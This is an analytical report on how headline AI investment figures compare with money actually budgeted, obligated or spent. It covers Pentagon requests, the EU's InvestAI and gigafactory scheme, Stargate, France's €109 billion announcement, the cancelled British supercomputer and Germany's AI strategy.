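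Other reports give different figures for the same infrastructure programme. Edwards (2026), in *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization*, gives $29.5 billion for the "AI Arsenal initiative", while Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* gives $4.2 billion, taken from the Pentagon's procurement tables. The $4.2 billion excludes money in other accounts, and the $29.5 billion probably covers only part of the programme too.

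| What is counted | Amount | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department AI research in NITRD's count, fiscal 2026 | $0.6 billion | Request |
| AI efforts the department could identify directly, fiscal 2022 | $0.9 billion | Request |
| Sovereign AI infrastructure, procurement tables only, fiscal 2027 | $4.2 billion | Request |
| "AI Arsenal" supercomputing, fiscal 2027 | $29.5 billion | Request |
| Sovereign AI infrastructure, all accounts, fiscal 2027 | $46.0 billion | Request |
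| AI with joint command and control, fiscal 2027 | $58.5 billion | Request |
| All "next generation technology and autonomy", fiscal 2027 | $102.5 billion | Request |

The widest total adds $53.6 billion for drones, most of which has little to do with AI. The drone money includes $16.9 billion to buy unmanned systems and signal demand to manufacturers, $14.4 billion for defences against enemy drones and $13.5 billion for logistics. The software that lets drones operate together, the part most clearly about AI, would get $4.5 billion, or 8 percent of the drone money.

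None of these large sums had become law by late November 2026, nearly two months into the fiscal year. All $102.5 billion is part of a $350 billion package that the White House wanted Congress to pass through reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass some budget bills by a simple majority. Such money is "mandatory", meaning it would come from a one-time law outside the annual appropriations. Arms Control Association's *Costs Soar in $1.45 Trillion Defense Request* quotes Mitch McConnell, who chairs the Senate's defence appropriations subcommittee, as preferring regular appropriations. In November Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026).

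Senate appropriators have tried to save part of the package. Their bill moves nearly $69 billion of it into the regular budget, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*. At least $9.4 billion of that is for Golden Dome, a planned missile shield, which leaves less than $60 billion for everything else, including munitions and drones. In the committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the senators argue that progress depends on steady annual increases and that "one-time infusions of cash alone" won't achieve it.

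The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops military drones, is the clearest example of funding that depends on the package. It received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026, and the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for 2027, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). Only $1 billion of the request was in the regular budget. The full request is about 240 times the group's 2026 funding, and the regular part alone is a little more than four times.

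### Contract ceilings and obligations

Unlike budget requests, contract records can show money that agencies have legally promised. For each contract, the federal database lists both the amount obligated so far and the potential value, which is what the government would pay if it used every option and ordered everything the contract allows. News reports tend to use the potential value because announcements do.

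An agreement's announced value can be much larger than the amount the government obligates when it signs. In June 2025 the Defense Department announced a $200 million agreement with OpenAI to develop AI prototypes. According to the official notice, the department obligated just under $2 million at signing, or 1 percent. It may have obligated more later, but it didn't have to.

Researchers at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, found the same pattern across the government in 2024. They compared federal AI contracts as of August 2022 and August 2023:

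| AI contracts | August 2022 | August 2023 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money obligated | $261 million | $675 million | 2.6 times |
| Potential value | $355 million | $4.56 billion | 12.8 times |

Defence contracts made up about 95 percent of the potential value of federal AI contracts in 2023. Only $675 million, about 15 percent of the potential value, was binding. The larger ceilings still suggest that agencies expected to buy more, and the government had clearly become more interested in AI.

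Contract counts depend on definitions as much as research counts do. Stanford's AI Index put federal AI contract spending in 2022 at $3.3 billion, more than twelve times the obligations that Brookings found for roughly the same period. The index used data from Govini, an analytics company that included technologies such as autonomy and computer vision, many of which a search for contracts described as AI will miss. Neither count includes grants, which pay for most university research. Some contracts also use money from budgets that NITRD has already counted, so adding contract totals to research totals would count that money twice.

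### The $32 billion recommendation

The most ambitious figure for American AI research came from the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created in 2018. The commission recommended in its final report, in March 2021, that the government double civilian spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in fiscal 2026.

That schedule implied $8 billion in 2024 and $16 billion in 2025. NITRD's figures for those years, excluding the Defense Department, are $3.1 billion and $3.3 billion. For 2026 the White House requested about $2.2 billion, 7 percent of the target. If Congress instead kept AI research funding at its 2025 level, which is plausible given what it did for the NSF, the government provided about 10 percent of the target.

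Doubling a budget every year for four years was unlikely. It would have made civilian AI research alone more than three times as large as the entire NSF budget, and more than a sixth of the $181.4 billion the White House requested for all federal R&D in 2026. Universities would also have struggled to find enough qualified researchers to spend the money well. The commission was trying to change priorities, and a large round target can help with that even if nobody meets it.

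The recommendation remained influential after the government had fallen far behind it. A bipartisan group of senators endorsed the $32 billion figure in May 2024. That September, the Special Competitive Studies Project (2024), a think tank that grew out of the commission, cited both the commission's report and the senators' report in a white paper and warned that China was increasing public research spending to close the gap.

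The Pentagon's $46 billion request for AI infrastructure does not count toward the commission's $32 billion target, which was for civilian research. The request is for military computing that Congress had not agreed to buy. A politician could still one day cite it to claim that the government had exceeded the target.

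## How the European Union's AI investment totals are assembled

The European Union's largest AI figures mostly cover money that others would spend, not the EU itself, whereas the largest American requests for AI cover money that the federal government would spend.

In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission (the EU's executive body), told a summit in Paris that a new initiative, InvestAI, aimed to mobilise €200 billion for AI in Europe. In the speech, which Warso and Keseru quote, she said that €150 billion of this was a pledge by "providers, investors and industry" under a private scheme, the European AI Champions Initiative, and that the EU could "top up" the pledge by €50 billion.

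Companies and investors had promised three-quarters of the total, but the Commission had no power to make them keep the promise. The scheme has published little about how it will allocate or pay out the money.

The EU's €50 billion share of InvestAI was not a new budget either. EU governments agree the Union's budget for seven years at a time, and the one for 2021 to 2027 has no line for InvestAI. The first money comes from existing programmes, including InvestEU, which uses the EU budget to guarantee loans and investments by the European Investment Bank and other lenders. The rest will presumably have to come from those lenders, national governments or later budgets.

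### Multiplying public money

Most mobilisation targets start from a sum of public money and an assumption about how much private money each public euro will attract. The assumed multiple varies considerably between schemes.

| Scheme | Public money | Intended total | Total per public euro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence Equity Facility, 2024–27 | €175 million | about €500 million | 2.9 |
| AI gigafactories, 2026 call | up to €10 billion | €30 billion | 3 |
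| TechEU, 2025–27 | €70 billion | €250 billion | 3.6 |
| InvestAI | €50 billion | €200 billion | 4 |
| InvestEU support for AI start-ups, 2024 | €100 million | €1.1 billion | 11 |

TechEU is the European Investment Bank's programme for financing innovation, and AI is only one of its priorities. The €70 billion is public in that governments own the bank, but the bank borrows most of what it lends rather than getting it from taxpayers.

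Some evidence supports a multiple of around four. The European Commission reported in 2024 that each euro from the European Innovation Council, which gives start-ups grants and buys shares in them, had come with €3.50 of private investment, for a total of €4.50. But a start-up good enough to win that money could probably have raised some private capital without it, so the ratio doesn't show how much private investment the public money caused.

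The schemes share money, so adding their intended totals together would count some of it more than once. InvestEU's rules and guarantee support both the Defence Equity Facility and InvestAI, and the European Investment Bank or its sister fund takes part in every scheme in the table except possibly the gigafactories' purchases of computing time.

The Commission had assembled a smaller total in the same way a year before InvestAI. In January 2024 it announced a package for AI start-ups worth "around EUR 4 billion". The listed parts come to about €3.8 billion:

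| Part of the 2024 package | Amount | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|
| AI supercomputers and related services | €2.1 billion | The EU and member states |
| Start-up finance | €1.1 billion | €100 million through InvestEU, the rest other investors |
| New uses of generative AI | €500 million | Two existing EU programmes |
| Language technology and digital models of cities | about €100 million | Member states, with EU support |

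More than a quarter of the package was expected investment by others. The €500 million came from Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, and Digital Europe, which pays for computing infrastructure and skills. The Commission had said in 2018 that it would invest €1 billion a year in AI from these two programmes, so this part of the package may have been money it had promised six years earlier.

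### The gigafactories

The most concrete part of InvestAI was a €20 billion facility for up to five AI gigafactories, which are very large data centres for training and running AI models. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) quotes a September 2025 speech in which von der Leyen said "we are massively investing in European AI Gigafactories". The EU didn't have a legal framework for supporting a gigafactory until January 2026, and it didn't invite bids until July 2026.

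Council Regulation 2026/150 provides the legal framework and gave the job to the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which pools EU, national and industry money to build supercomputers. The regulation limits the EU's share to 17 percent of a site's capital cost. It also caps the EU's total contribution to EuroHPC at €4.12 billion, which has to pay for supercomputers, smaller "AI factories" and quantum computing as well. That is only about €1 billion more than the €3.08 billion cap in the 2021 regulation.

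By the time of the call, the plan had grown to seven sites. Sedlák's *Sliby vs. realita*, an article on the Czech news site Lupa.cz, reports that the Commission originally wanted to invest €20 billion but ended up with €10 billion from EU funds and national budgets together. The average per site fell from €4 billion to about €1.4 billion.

The EU itself would provide at most half of the €10 billion. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026), an EU information site, lists the limits for each project, and multiplying them by the number of sites gives the totals:

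| | Sites | EU money per site, phase one | EU money per site, phase two | EU total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lot 1, medium sites | up to 4 | up to €100 million | up to €400 million | €2 billion |
| Lot 2, larger sites | up to 3 | up to €200 million | up to €800 million | €3 billion |
| All sites | up to 7 | €1 billion in total | €4 billion in total | €5 billion |

Member states are supposed to match the EU's €5 billion, which brings the public total to €10 billion.

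The €30 billion headline figure can be derived from the 17 percent limit. If the EU's maximum of €5 billion were 17 percent of the cost of all seven sites, the total would be €29.4 billion. The Commission's estimate that each site needs at least €4 billion to €5 billion gives a similar total of €28 billion to €35 billion. So the "expected" €20 billion of private money seems to be the sites' estimated cost minus the most that governments would pay, rather than a total of offers from investors.

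EuroHPC will spend the money on computing time that the EU and participating countries buy from the sites. *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (EuroHPC JU, 2026) describes the governments as an "anchor customer" whose orders make it less risky for private investors to build. It adds that most of the public money will come from the next long-term EU budget, which starts in 2028. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) reports that only about €1 billion was committed, which matches the EU's total for phase one.

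Headlines that day gave different sums. Associated Press' *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026) converts a figure of €10 billion, which the article calls funding on offer. Stan's headline gives €30 billion. The EU could commit about €1 billion from its current budget.

The figures for computing power are also easy to overstate. Stan reports that each site would have at least 100,000 advanced chips, making it about four times as powerful as Europe's largest data centres. That standard applies only to Lot 2 in phase two. The four medium sites need only three times the capacity of the strongest existing AI factory, or about 75,000 chips by the same conversion.

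### After the deadline moved

The body running the programme had planned to open the call in February 2026 "or later". It opened on 30 July, with bids due on 12 November. EuroHPC extended the deadline three times before anyone had to submit a final bid.

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| 22 October 2026 | Press reports of an extension from 12 November to 3 December |
| 5 November | Lot 1 deadline moved to 4 February 2027 |
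| 30 November | Press reports that the Lot 2 deadline had moved to 30 December |

Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) attributed the October extension to a lack of bids. A lack of bids three weeks before the deadline is weak evidence that companies had lost interest, because bidders for contracts of this size tend to wait until the last days.

The reason given in November, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), was that member states needed time to complete their budget procedures and submit financial commitments. So three months after the launch, some governments had not yet secured their part of the €10 billion. EuroHPC also told bidders that they would have to resubmit because, for technical reasons, it would disregard every draft or bid already in its system.

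The delays annoyed at least one bidder, České Radiokomunikace, a Czech company that wants to expand a data centre near Prague. Jan Kavalírek, who works on its gigafactory project, told Sedlák that another unexpected postponement didn't look very professional. A Spanish group is bidding for a larger site, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026). It includes the national and Catalan governments, Banco Santander, the builder ACS and Telefónica. Serious companies have spent time on the scheme, so some private money may well follow.

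As of early December 2026, no consortium had won a contract. The Commission still expects to choose winners in early 2027, although that leaves little time for Lot 1 if bids arrive in February. Sites then have up to 18 months to start operating. Governments are buying computing time, which sites can't deliver until they are running, so substantial payments are unlikely before 2028, three years after von der Leyen's announcement.

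National commitments to the gigafactories are also conditional. Eighteen countries have signed the joint purchasing agreement, but there will be at most seven sites, though some may span several countries. In written answers to bidders before the call opened, EuroHPC JU said that a country's commitment lapses if no site there wins, unless the country chooses to support another one. The sum of the eighteen governments' promises will therefore probably exceed what they have to pay.

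### The targets of 2018

The EU's earlier AI target had the same weakness and ran long enough for auditors to examine it. In 2018 the Commission set out to raise total public and private AI investment in the Union to €20 billion over 2018 to 2020, and then to €20 billion a year for the next decade. The EU planned to provide €1.5 billion from its own budget over the first three years, or 7.5 percent of the first target, and €1 billion a year from 2021 to 2027, or 5 percent of the second. National governments and companies would have to provide the rest.

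In 2024 the European Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's accounts and programmes, published an audit of these plans. It found that nobody had settled how much each member state would contribute, and that the Commission had no proper system for monitoring how AI investments performed. As a result there was "no EU overview". The auditors also called the targets, unchanged since 2018, vague and outdated.

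The auditors found that the Commission had generally managed to increase EU spending on AI research projects but had not significantly raised co-financing from companies. They also found that it needed to do more to get the results of that research into use.

In its published reply, the Commission says that the EU provided more than €3 billion for AI in 2021 and 2022, well above the planned €1 billion a year. This total counts money "mobilised in the calls for proposals", which is the amount applicants can compete for, rather than money paid out. The EU signs the grants later and pays them over several years.

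A dispute about start-up finance shows more clearly how much totals depend on the stage at which money is counted. The auditors looked at the shares that the European Innovation Council had paid for by the end of 2022 and concluded that it had done little for AI companies. The Commission replied that the council had given AI companies €550 million of "equity support" between 2018 and 2023. But elsewhere in the same reply it reported €105 million for 2019 and 2020 and €440 million for 2021 to 2023, a total of €545 million, and described both amounts as grants and equity together. Part of the later amount was "proposed investments". So the €550 million probably includes grants and share purchases that had not yet happened.

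The Commission accepted the advice to reassess its overall target, admitting that the 2018 target "can no longer serve as a benchmark" because generative AI had brought an unexpected surge of investment. But it refused to agree national targets with member states. It argued that governments chasing their own totals would duplicate work in popular areas and neglect others, and that shared projects such as supercomputers are cheaper per user. That is a reasonable case for joint projects, but not an explanation of how a shared target can work when no government is responsible for any part of it.

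### Why the Commission won't label AI spending

The auditors also recommended that officials label AI spending the same way across the whole EU budget, both when planning it and when paying it out. The European Commission refused for three related reasons.

One reason is legal. When the EU agreed its 2021–2027 budget, its institutions required officials to track spending on climate, biodiversity and gender equality across the whole budget, but not spending on AI. The rules for individual programmes don't require recipients to supply data about AI either. The Commission says it can't track AI spending across the budget without such rules.

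Tracking the money also poses practical problems. It takes a lot of work, suitable software, and data from every body that handles the money. It would also add to the paperwork of recipients and national governments, which the Commission has promised to reduce.

These obstacles are real, but they are greater for some parts of the budget than for others. The Commission already labels AI in Horizon Europe projects and partly bases its €3 billion claim on those labels, so it can evidently do this where it awards the grants itself. The difficulty is greatest for regional funds, which national authorities distribute through their own procedures. The legal obstacle is also temporary, because new programme rules will come with the budget that starts in 2028, and the EU could include a reporting requirement in them.

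Even with a label, someone would have to decide how much of some grants to count as AI. Horizon Europe, for example, pays for hospital projects that use machine learning as one tool among many, and all, some or none of that money could be counted. American agencies face the same choice, and the US National Institutes of Health appears to use fixed percentages. If the rule were consistent, outsiders could at least compare one year with the next.

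### Which payments can be followed

Without a common label, how much an outsider can learn depends on who handles the money. Warso and Keseru map the main channels.

| Channel | How the money moves | What makes AI hard to find |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon Europe | Grants, mostly to groups of universities and companies | AI is spread over many research areas |
| Digital Europe | Grants and purchases | Less hard, as AI has its own objective |
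| Regional and social funds | National authorities award grants and loans | The categories for reporting have no code for AI |
| Covid recovery fund | Grants and loans to national treasuries when they meet milestones | Payments aren't tied to individual projects |
| InvestEU | Guarantees for other lenders | No AI label, and the EU pays only for losses |
| European Investment Fund | Money for private funds, which invest in companies | The final recipient is at least one step away |

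Horizon Europe is the easiest to study from outside. The EU publishes the programme's research projects in an online database, so an analyst can search the descriptions for AI, much as others did with Chinese grants. The recovery fund is the hardest. Each country had to devote at least 20 percent of its recovery plan to digital projects, and many plans included AI. But the EU paid national treasuries for reaching agreed goals, so finding the AI money means going through each government's accounts.

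These channels also overlap. EuroHPC combines money from Horizon Europe, Digital Europe, an infrastructure programme and national governments, and governments can use regional or recovery money for their share. An analyst who adds the regional fund's spending to the full cost of a supercomputer may count the same euros twice.

Gaps like these make it easy to present old money again, as the Commission appears to have done when its 2025 Apply AI Strategy repeated the €1 billion a year promised in 2018. That promise was worth €7 billion over the seven-year budget. Someone who treated the 2025 figure as additional, and assumed that it also covered seven years, would get €14 billion. To prove that the second announcement contained no extra money, an analyst would need a full record of payments before and after it, and no such record exists for AI. The matching amounts and programmes are good evidence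 that the money is the same, but not proof.

Several EU initiatives are designed to redirect existing money without increasing the total. The Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform, for instance, steers funds from research, defence and regional programmes towards favoured technologies, including AI. This can be a sensible use of a budget, since it concentrates money that officials might otherwise spread thinly.

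Two of the Commission's totals are also the same size, at €10 billion. In April 2025 it described plans to invest up to that amount in supercomputers and AI factories from 2021 to 2027, counting EU, national and private money. The €10 billion for gigafactories is additional, entirely public, and will mostly arrive after 2027. A reader could confuse the two totals, or add them and assume the sum was all public money.

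### Estimating investment from national accounts

The Commission also needs to know whether total AI investment is rising, but it can't collect spending records from every company. Its economists therefore estimate it from national accounts, the statistics that governments use to calculate the size of the economy. The Commission's Joint Research Centre published such estimates, most recently in 2022. The OECD and the Commission developed the method further in the 2025 working paper by Fonteneau and colleagues.

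Economists multiply each broad category of spending by an "AI intensity coefficient", the fraction they attribute to AI from data such as patents and education statistics, and add up the results:

*total AI investment = (spending in category 1 × coefficient 1) + (spending in category 2 × coefficient 2) + …*

Suppose a country spends €100 billion a year on software, €200 billion on computing specialists and €60 billion on research, and the coefficients are 5, 3 and 2 percent. AI investment is then €5 billion + €6 billion + €1.2 billion, or €12.2 billion. If the true coefficients are 50 percent higher, the total is €18.3 billion.

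Suppose the government moves €500 million of research grants from physics to AI. A count of AI grants goes up by €500 million. The estimate from national accounts doesn't change, because the country still spends €60 billion on research. It will change only when the shift shows up in the patents or other data behind the coefficient, which may take years. Conversely, if accounting software becomes more expensive and the country's software bill rises by 10 percent, estimated AI investment goes up by €500 million although nobody has bought any more AI.

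The method is still useful because it treats every country the same way and includes spending that no list of grants could capture, such as a bank's spending on its own programmers to build a fraud detector. That makes it better than press releases for comparing Europe with the United States, provided the coefficients are about equally wrong for both.

It is a mistake to use the OECD's estimate to check whether an investment promise has been kept. The estimate puts the Union's spending in 2023 at €257 billion, almost thirteen times its €20 billion annual target and more than the €200 billion that InvestAI set out to mobilise two years later. The OECD's definition covers far more than the companies in the private pledge probably had in mind, so the comparison doesn't prove that they promised only what they would have spent anyway. But it does mean that Europe could reach €200 billion on paper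 without InvestAI attracting any additional investment.

A third method falls between these two. In 2021, OECD researchers searched project descriptions in 13 government research databases, from eight countries and the EU, for grants that involved AI. Warso and Keseru list this work among earlier attempts to measure AI funding. Because the method starts from real awards, an analyst can inspect the projects behind the total and dispute whether each one belongs. But it covers only government research money, so it would miss the guaranteed loans, stakes in start-ups and payments for computing time at gigafactories that InvestAI relies on.

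## Announcements that rest on private pledges or have no budget behind them

The European Commission could point to some public money behind InvestAI, although companies and investors had pledged three-quarters of the total. Other governments have announced private investment to which they contribute nothing, or public money that isn't in their budgets. The private money may well arrive, but it is weak evidence of what the state is doing. Unbudgeted public money depends on ministers who may leave office before the payments are due.

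### Stargate

On 21 January 2025, President Trump announced Stargate, a venture he said would invest "$500 billion, at least" in American AI infrastructure. According to Fortune's *Elon Musk bashes Trump-backed $500 billion AI mega project* (2025), the investors committed to an initial $100 billion and "up to" $500 billion over four years, so Trump's figure was their maximum rather than a minimum.

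The Japanese investment group SoftBank and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, led the venture. The cloud company Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi state fund for AI, also agreed to invest. SoftBank said it would begin deploying the first $100 billion immediately.

Elon Musk, then an adviser to Trump, wrote the next day that the main investors didn't have the money and that SoftBank had "well under $10B secured". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that this was wrong and invited Musk to visit the first site. Musk was suing OpenAI and had reasons to belittle the project, but figures reported that week partly support his criticism. SoftBank had roughly $30 billion in cash, and Oracle had about $11 billion in cash and securities. SoftBank and OpenAI reportedly planned to contribute $19 billion each, and Oracle and MGX about $7 billion each. Those contributions would total $52 billion, about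 half of the first $100 billion and a tenth of the full sum. Other partners and lenders would have to supply the rest.

Developers often finance large buildings this way, borrowing against the rent a tenant has agreed to pay. But here it meant that most of the $500 billion depended on people who had not yet promised anything.

Some of the project was also older than the announcement. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), a site-by-site review that uses satellite images, dates the start of construction at the flagship site in Abilene, Texas, to the second quarter of 2024, more than six months before Trump spoke. In December 2024, SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, had also promised, alongside Trump, to invest $100 billion in the United States. It isn't clear whether this was the same $100 billion that Stargate was to spend first, so a total of the investments announced around Trump's return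 to office could count it twice.

The early months were slow. Six months after the launch the partners had spent only a fraction of their initial pledge, according to Haddon, in *Can Stargate actually spend $500 billion in 4 years?* The companies then named five more sites and said that, with their existing projects, they now planned nearly 7 gigawatts of capacity and more than $400 billion of investment over three years. (Data-centre capacity is usually given as the electrical power a site can draw.) By April 2026 Epoch AI found work at seven sites:

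| Site | Running, April 2026 | Planned | Construction began | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 0.6 GW | 1.2 GW | Q2 2024 | Q3 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 0 | 2.0 GW | Q3 2025 | Q4 2028 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 0 | 2.2 GW | Q4 2025 | Q4 2028 |
| Milam County, Texas | 0 | 1.2 GW | Q3 2025 | Q4 2028 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 0 | 1.3 GW | Q1 2026 | Q4 2028 |
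| Saline Township, Michigan | 0 | 1.4 GW | Q4 2025 | Q4 2028 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | 0 | under 0.3 GW | Q4 2025 | Unknown |

The total is over 9 gigawatts, close to New York City's peak demand, and about 6 percent of it was running.

The companies' own figures imply a cost of about $57 billion per gigawatt, so the working part of Abilene cost roughly $34 billion. Work on the other sites adds to that, but in April most of them had only foundations or steel frames, and the chips, which cost the most, go in last. So fifteen months after the launch, total spending was probably still below the first $100 billion. This estimate is rough because older chips cost less than the ones the later sites will use.

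Epoch AI thought there was still time to finish by 2029 but expected difficulty with financing, equipment and local opposition. OpenAI had already dropped its plan to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts and decided to put the extra capacity elsewhere, after which Microsoft took the adjoining 900 megawatts. The United States lost nothing by this, but Microsoft's 900 megawatts no longer belong in Stargate's total. In Lordstown, where the site is mainly a server factory, local officials have banned future data centres.

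The project's planned capacity kept growing through 2026. In August, OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). That campus is larger than the seven sites in the table combined. A lease is more binding than a pledge, and a landlord can borrow against it. But SoftBank and OpenAI were both founders of Stargate, so the lease doesn't bring in a new payer.

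There was physical progress too. In its September update to *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, Epoch AI still expected the site to reach its projected size in the last quarter of 2028, with slightly more computing power than it had forecast in April. *Texas Clears the Way* (Thomas, 2026) reports that in November Texas approved a gas plant of nearly 2.6 gigawatts for the Shackelford County campus. An earlier permit had allowed only 709 megawatts, about a third of what the site is meant to draw. The approval came shortly before a change of governor, and the governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, had said during the campaign that she would pause data-centre permits until the state had new safeguards.

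Musk was right that Stargate's investors hadn't secured most of the money in January 2025, but some of the largest data centres in the world are now being built under the Stargate name.

The Stargate figures are not evidence of American public spending. None of the reported equity came from the US government, and the only state money in it came from Abu Dhabi. However, the OECD's database of national AI policies lists *The Stargate Project* (2026) as a US initiative with a $500 billion investment commitment, although the entry names the funders. An analyst who exported the sums without reading the descriptions would credit the United States with an extra $125 billion a year, about thirty times the amount federal agencies classified as AI research in 2025.

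### France's €109 billion

On the eve of the Paris AI summit, less than three weeks after Stargate was announced, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of AI investment in France and compared it to the American project. The money was to come mostly from private and foreign investors. The Canadian investment firm Brookfield offered €20 billion, and the United Arab Emirates offered €30 billion to €50 billion for a data-centre campus. The €20 billion difference between the low and high ends of the Emirati offer equals nearly a fifth of the announced total.

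It is hard to say how much of the €109 billion investors have since put into contracts or buildings. Most of the news has been about further pledges. In June 2026, *France attracted over EUR110 billion in AI and data center pledges* (Chang, 2026) reported that investors had pledged more than €110 billion for AI and data centres at that year's Choose France summit, a government event for international investors. Of this, €75 billion was a single commitment for three sites in the north. In November, data centres were again central to the digital projects promoted under the Choose France label, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Choose France* (2026).

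The totals for February 2025 and June 2026 are almost identical, so a reader could easily confuse them. Adding them gives about €220 billion, which is right only if no project appears in both.

The June pledges would add about 10 gigawatts, as much as Stargate's seven sites, at about $13 billion per gigawatt against Stargate's $57 billion. French building costs can't explain a gap that large. The French sum probably covers either land, buildings and electrical equipment, with tenants buying the chips, or only the first phase of sites whose full capacity is counted in the 10 gigawatts. In either case, comparing the euro and dollar totals is a poor way to judge the relative size of the two programmes.

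Officials and investors at the summit warned that grid connections and permits could delay construction. These are ordinary obstacles for a data centre, and Stargate's builders have dealt with them partly by putting gas plants on site. Even a sincere, fully financed French pledge can therefore produce nothing for several years.

### The British supercomputer

In March 2023 the UK's Conservative government said it would invest £900 million in an "exascale" supercomputer, which can do a billion billion calculations a second, and in an AI Research Resource, a pool of computing power for researchers. It later raised the total for the two projects, promising £800 million for the supercomputer, at the University of Edinburgh, and £500 million for the research resource on top of £300 million already promised.

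After Labour won the general election in July 2024, the new government dropped the £800 million and the £500 million in August. BBC's *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans* noted that ministers had unveiled both less than a year before. City AM's *Government cancels £1.3bn in AI funding as spending cuts bite* reported the science department's explanation that the previous government had never put new money for them into its spending plans. The £300 million was in the plans and went ahead.

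Of the £1.6 billion that made up the later announcements, then, about 19 percent had a budget.

The science secretary, Peter Kyle, told a parliamentary committee in November that there had been nothing to cancel, and Times Higher Education's *Kyle* (2024) quotes him as saying that the Edinburgh project "did not exist in the first place". This is fair as a description of the accounts, but less fair to people who had acted on the promise. The university had already built a £31 million home for the machine, according to Times Higher Education's *Edinburgh supercomputer cancellation ‘is science’s HS2 moment’* (2024). The spending plans then in force also ended in March 2025, so they could not have covered most of the cost of a machine that would take years to build and run. British ministers often announce projects that outlast the current plans, and their successors usually find the money.

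Coveney and Highfield (2024), in *The UK can’t continue its shambolic stop-go approach to supercomputing*, blamed politics more generally and called for a long-term plan that would survive a change of government. Events in 2025 partly supported their view. In January the Labour government accepted a proposal to expand the AI Research Resource twentyfold by 2030, and in June it revived the Edinburgh supercomputer with up to £750 million. The June announcement came alongside a spending review, which sets departments' budgets for several years.

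The British government revived the supercomputer ten months after dropping it, for almost as much money. Both announcements are for the same computer, which had no funding during those ten months, so a list of British AI announcements that counts both would overstate supercomputing funding at £1.55 billion.

### Germany's five billion

Germany is a better test of whether ordinary public promises turn into payments, because members of parliament kept asking whether the money had been spent. In its AI strategy, published in November 2018, the federal government promised €3 billion by 2025. In 2020 it raised the sum to €5 billion.

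In March 2024, the German federal government answered an opposition question about how much had been paid out (Bundesregierung, 2024). The figures date from January, according to Plattform Lernende Systeme, an AI expert network.

| Stage | Amount | Share of the €5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Announced for 2018 to 2025 | €5.0 billion | 100% |
| Provided in budgets | €3.5 billion | 70% |
| Paid out or committed to projects | €3.01 billion | 60% |
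| Paid out | €1.97 billion | 39% |

With less than two years left, Germany had spent two-fifths of the headline sum. According to the government, the €3.5 billion came from three annual budgets, for 2019 to 2021, which supplied €500 million each, and an economic stimulus package, which supplied €2 billion. The stimulus package therefore covered all of the €2 billion added in 2020, and the €1.5 billion shortfall was the half of the original promise that had not been budgeted. Unless later budgets made up the difference, the strategy could not have paid out more than 70 percent of the announced total.

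OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* reports that by June 2024 the ministries had directed €3.38 billion, or 97 percent of the money budgeted to them, to specific projects. The money was paid out slowly, however. KI Bundesverband's *KIBV Statement KI Aktionsplan BMBF* (2023), a complaint from the German AI industry's association, put spending at only €1.28 billion by May 2023. The association wanted more money for its members, but its figure is consistent with the government's later one if payments were speeding up, as they usually do once projects have hired people.

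Other official totals are harder to reconcile. In February 2024 the German government told parliament that it had invested €1.54 billion in AI in 2022 and 2023, with the 2023 spending equal to about 0.19 percent of that year's federal budget. If all of that money belonged to the strategy, Germany would have spent only about €430 million in the first three years. More likely, the February figure also includes AI work funded from ministries' normal budgets, while the March figure counts only the strategy's additional money. About €390 million of the February total doesn't fit clearly into research, start-ups, infrastructure or professorships, the four uses the questioners had listed.

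In the same answer, the German government said it had no overall picture of what companies had invested or were planning to invest in AI in Germany. A government in that position can repeat the total that investors pledge, but it can't tell the public a few years later whether they invested the money.

Germany's newer promise is larger and vaguer. The government has said it will put at least €18 billion into its Hightech Agenda by 2029, but AI is one of six key technologies that share the money. Members of the Bundestag, the German parliament, pointed out in a written question that the agenda itself makes every measure subject to available budget funds. Few news reports of the €18 billion are likely to have mentioned this condition.

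Early payments for AI are modest. The German government's *Bilanz des ersten Regierungsjahres der Bundesministerin für Forschung, Technologie und Raumfahrt* (2026), an answer about the research minister's first year, says that the ministry paid out about €204 million for AI in 2025 and €30 million in the first three months of 2026, with another €178 million committed. AI received roughly 14 percent of the €1.5 billion or so paid out for the six technologies in 2025. These figures cover only one ministry's direct funding for the six technologies, so they are a poor comparison with the €836 million that all ministries had committed to AI for 2024. The ministry also attributes some of the underspending to the late release of blocked money. If AI kept its 14 percent share, it would receive about €2.5 billion of the €18 billion.

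### What a reader can check on the day

Readers of an announcement can check who will pay and how much those funders have promised from their own funds. Investors were to pay for Stargate and the French pledges, so neither sum should count as government spending. Within two days of the Stargate announcement, press reports indicated that its investors had promised about a tenth of the total from their own funds.

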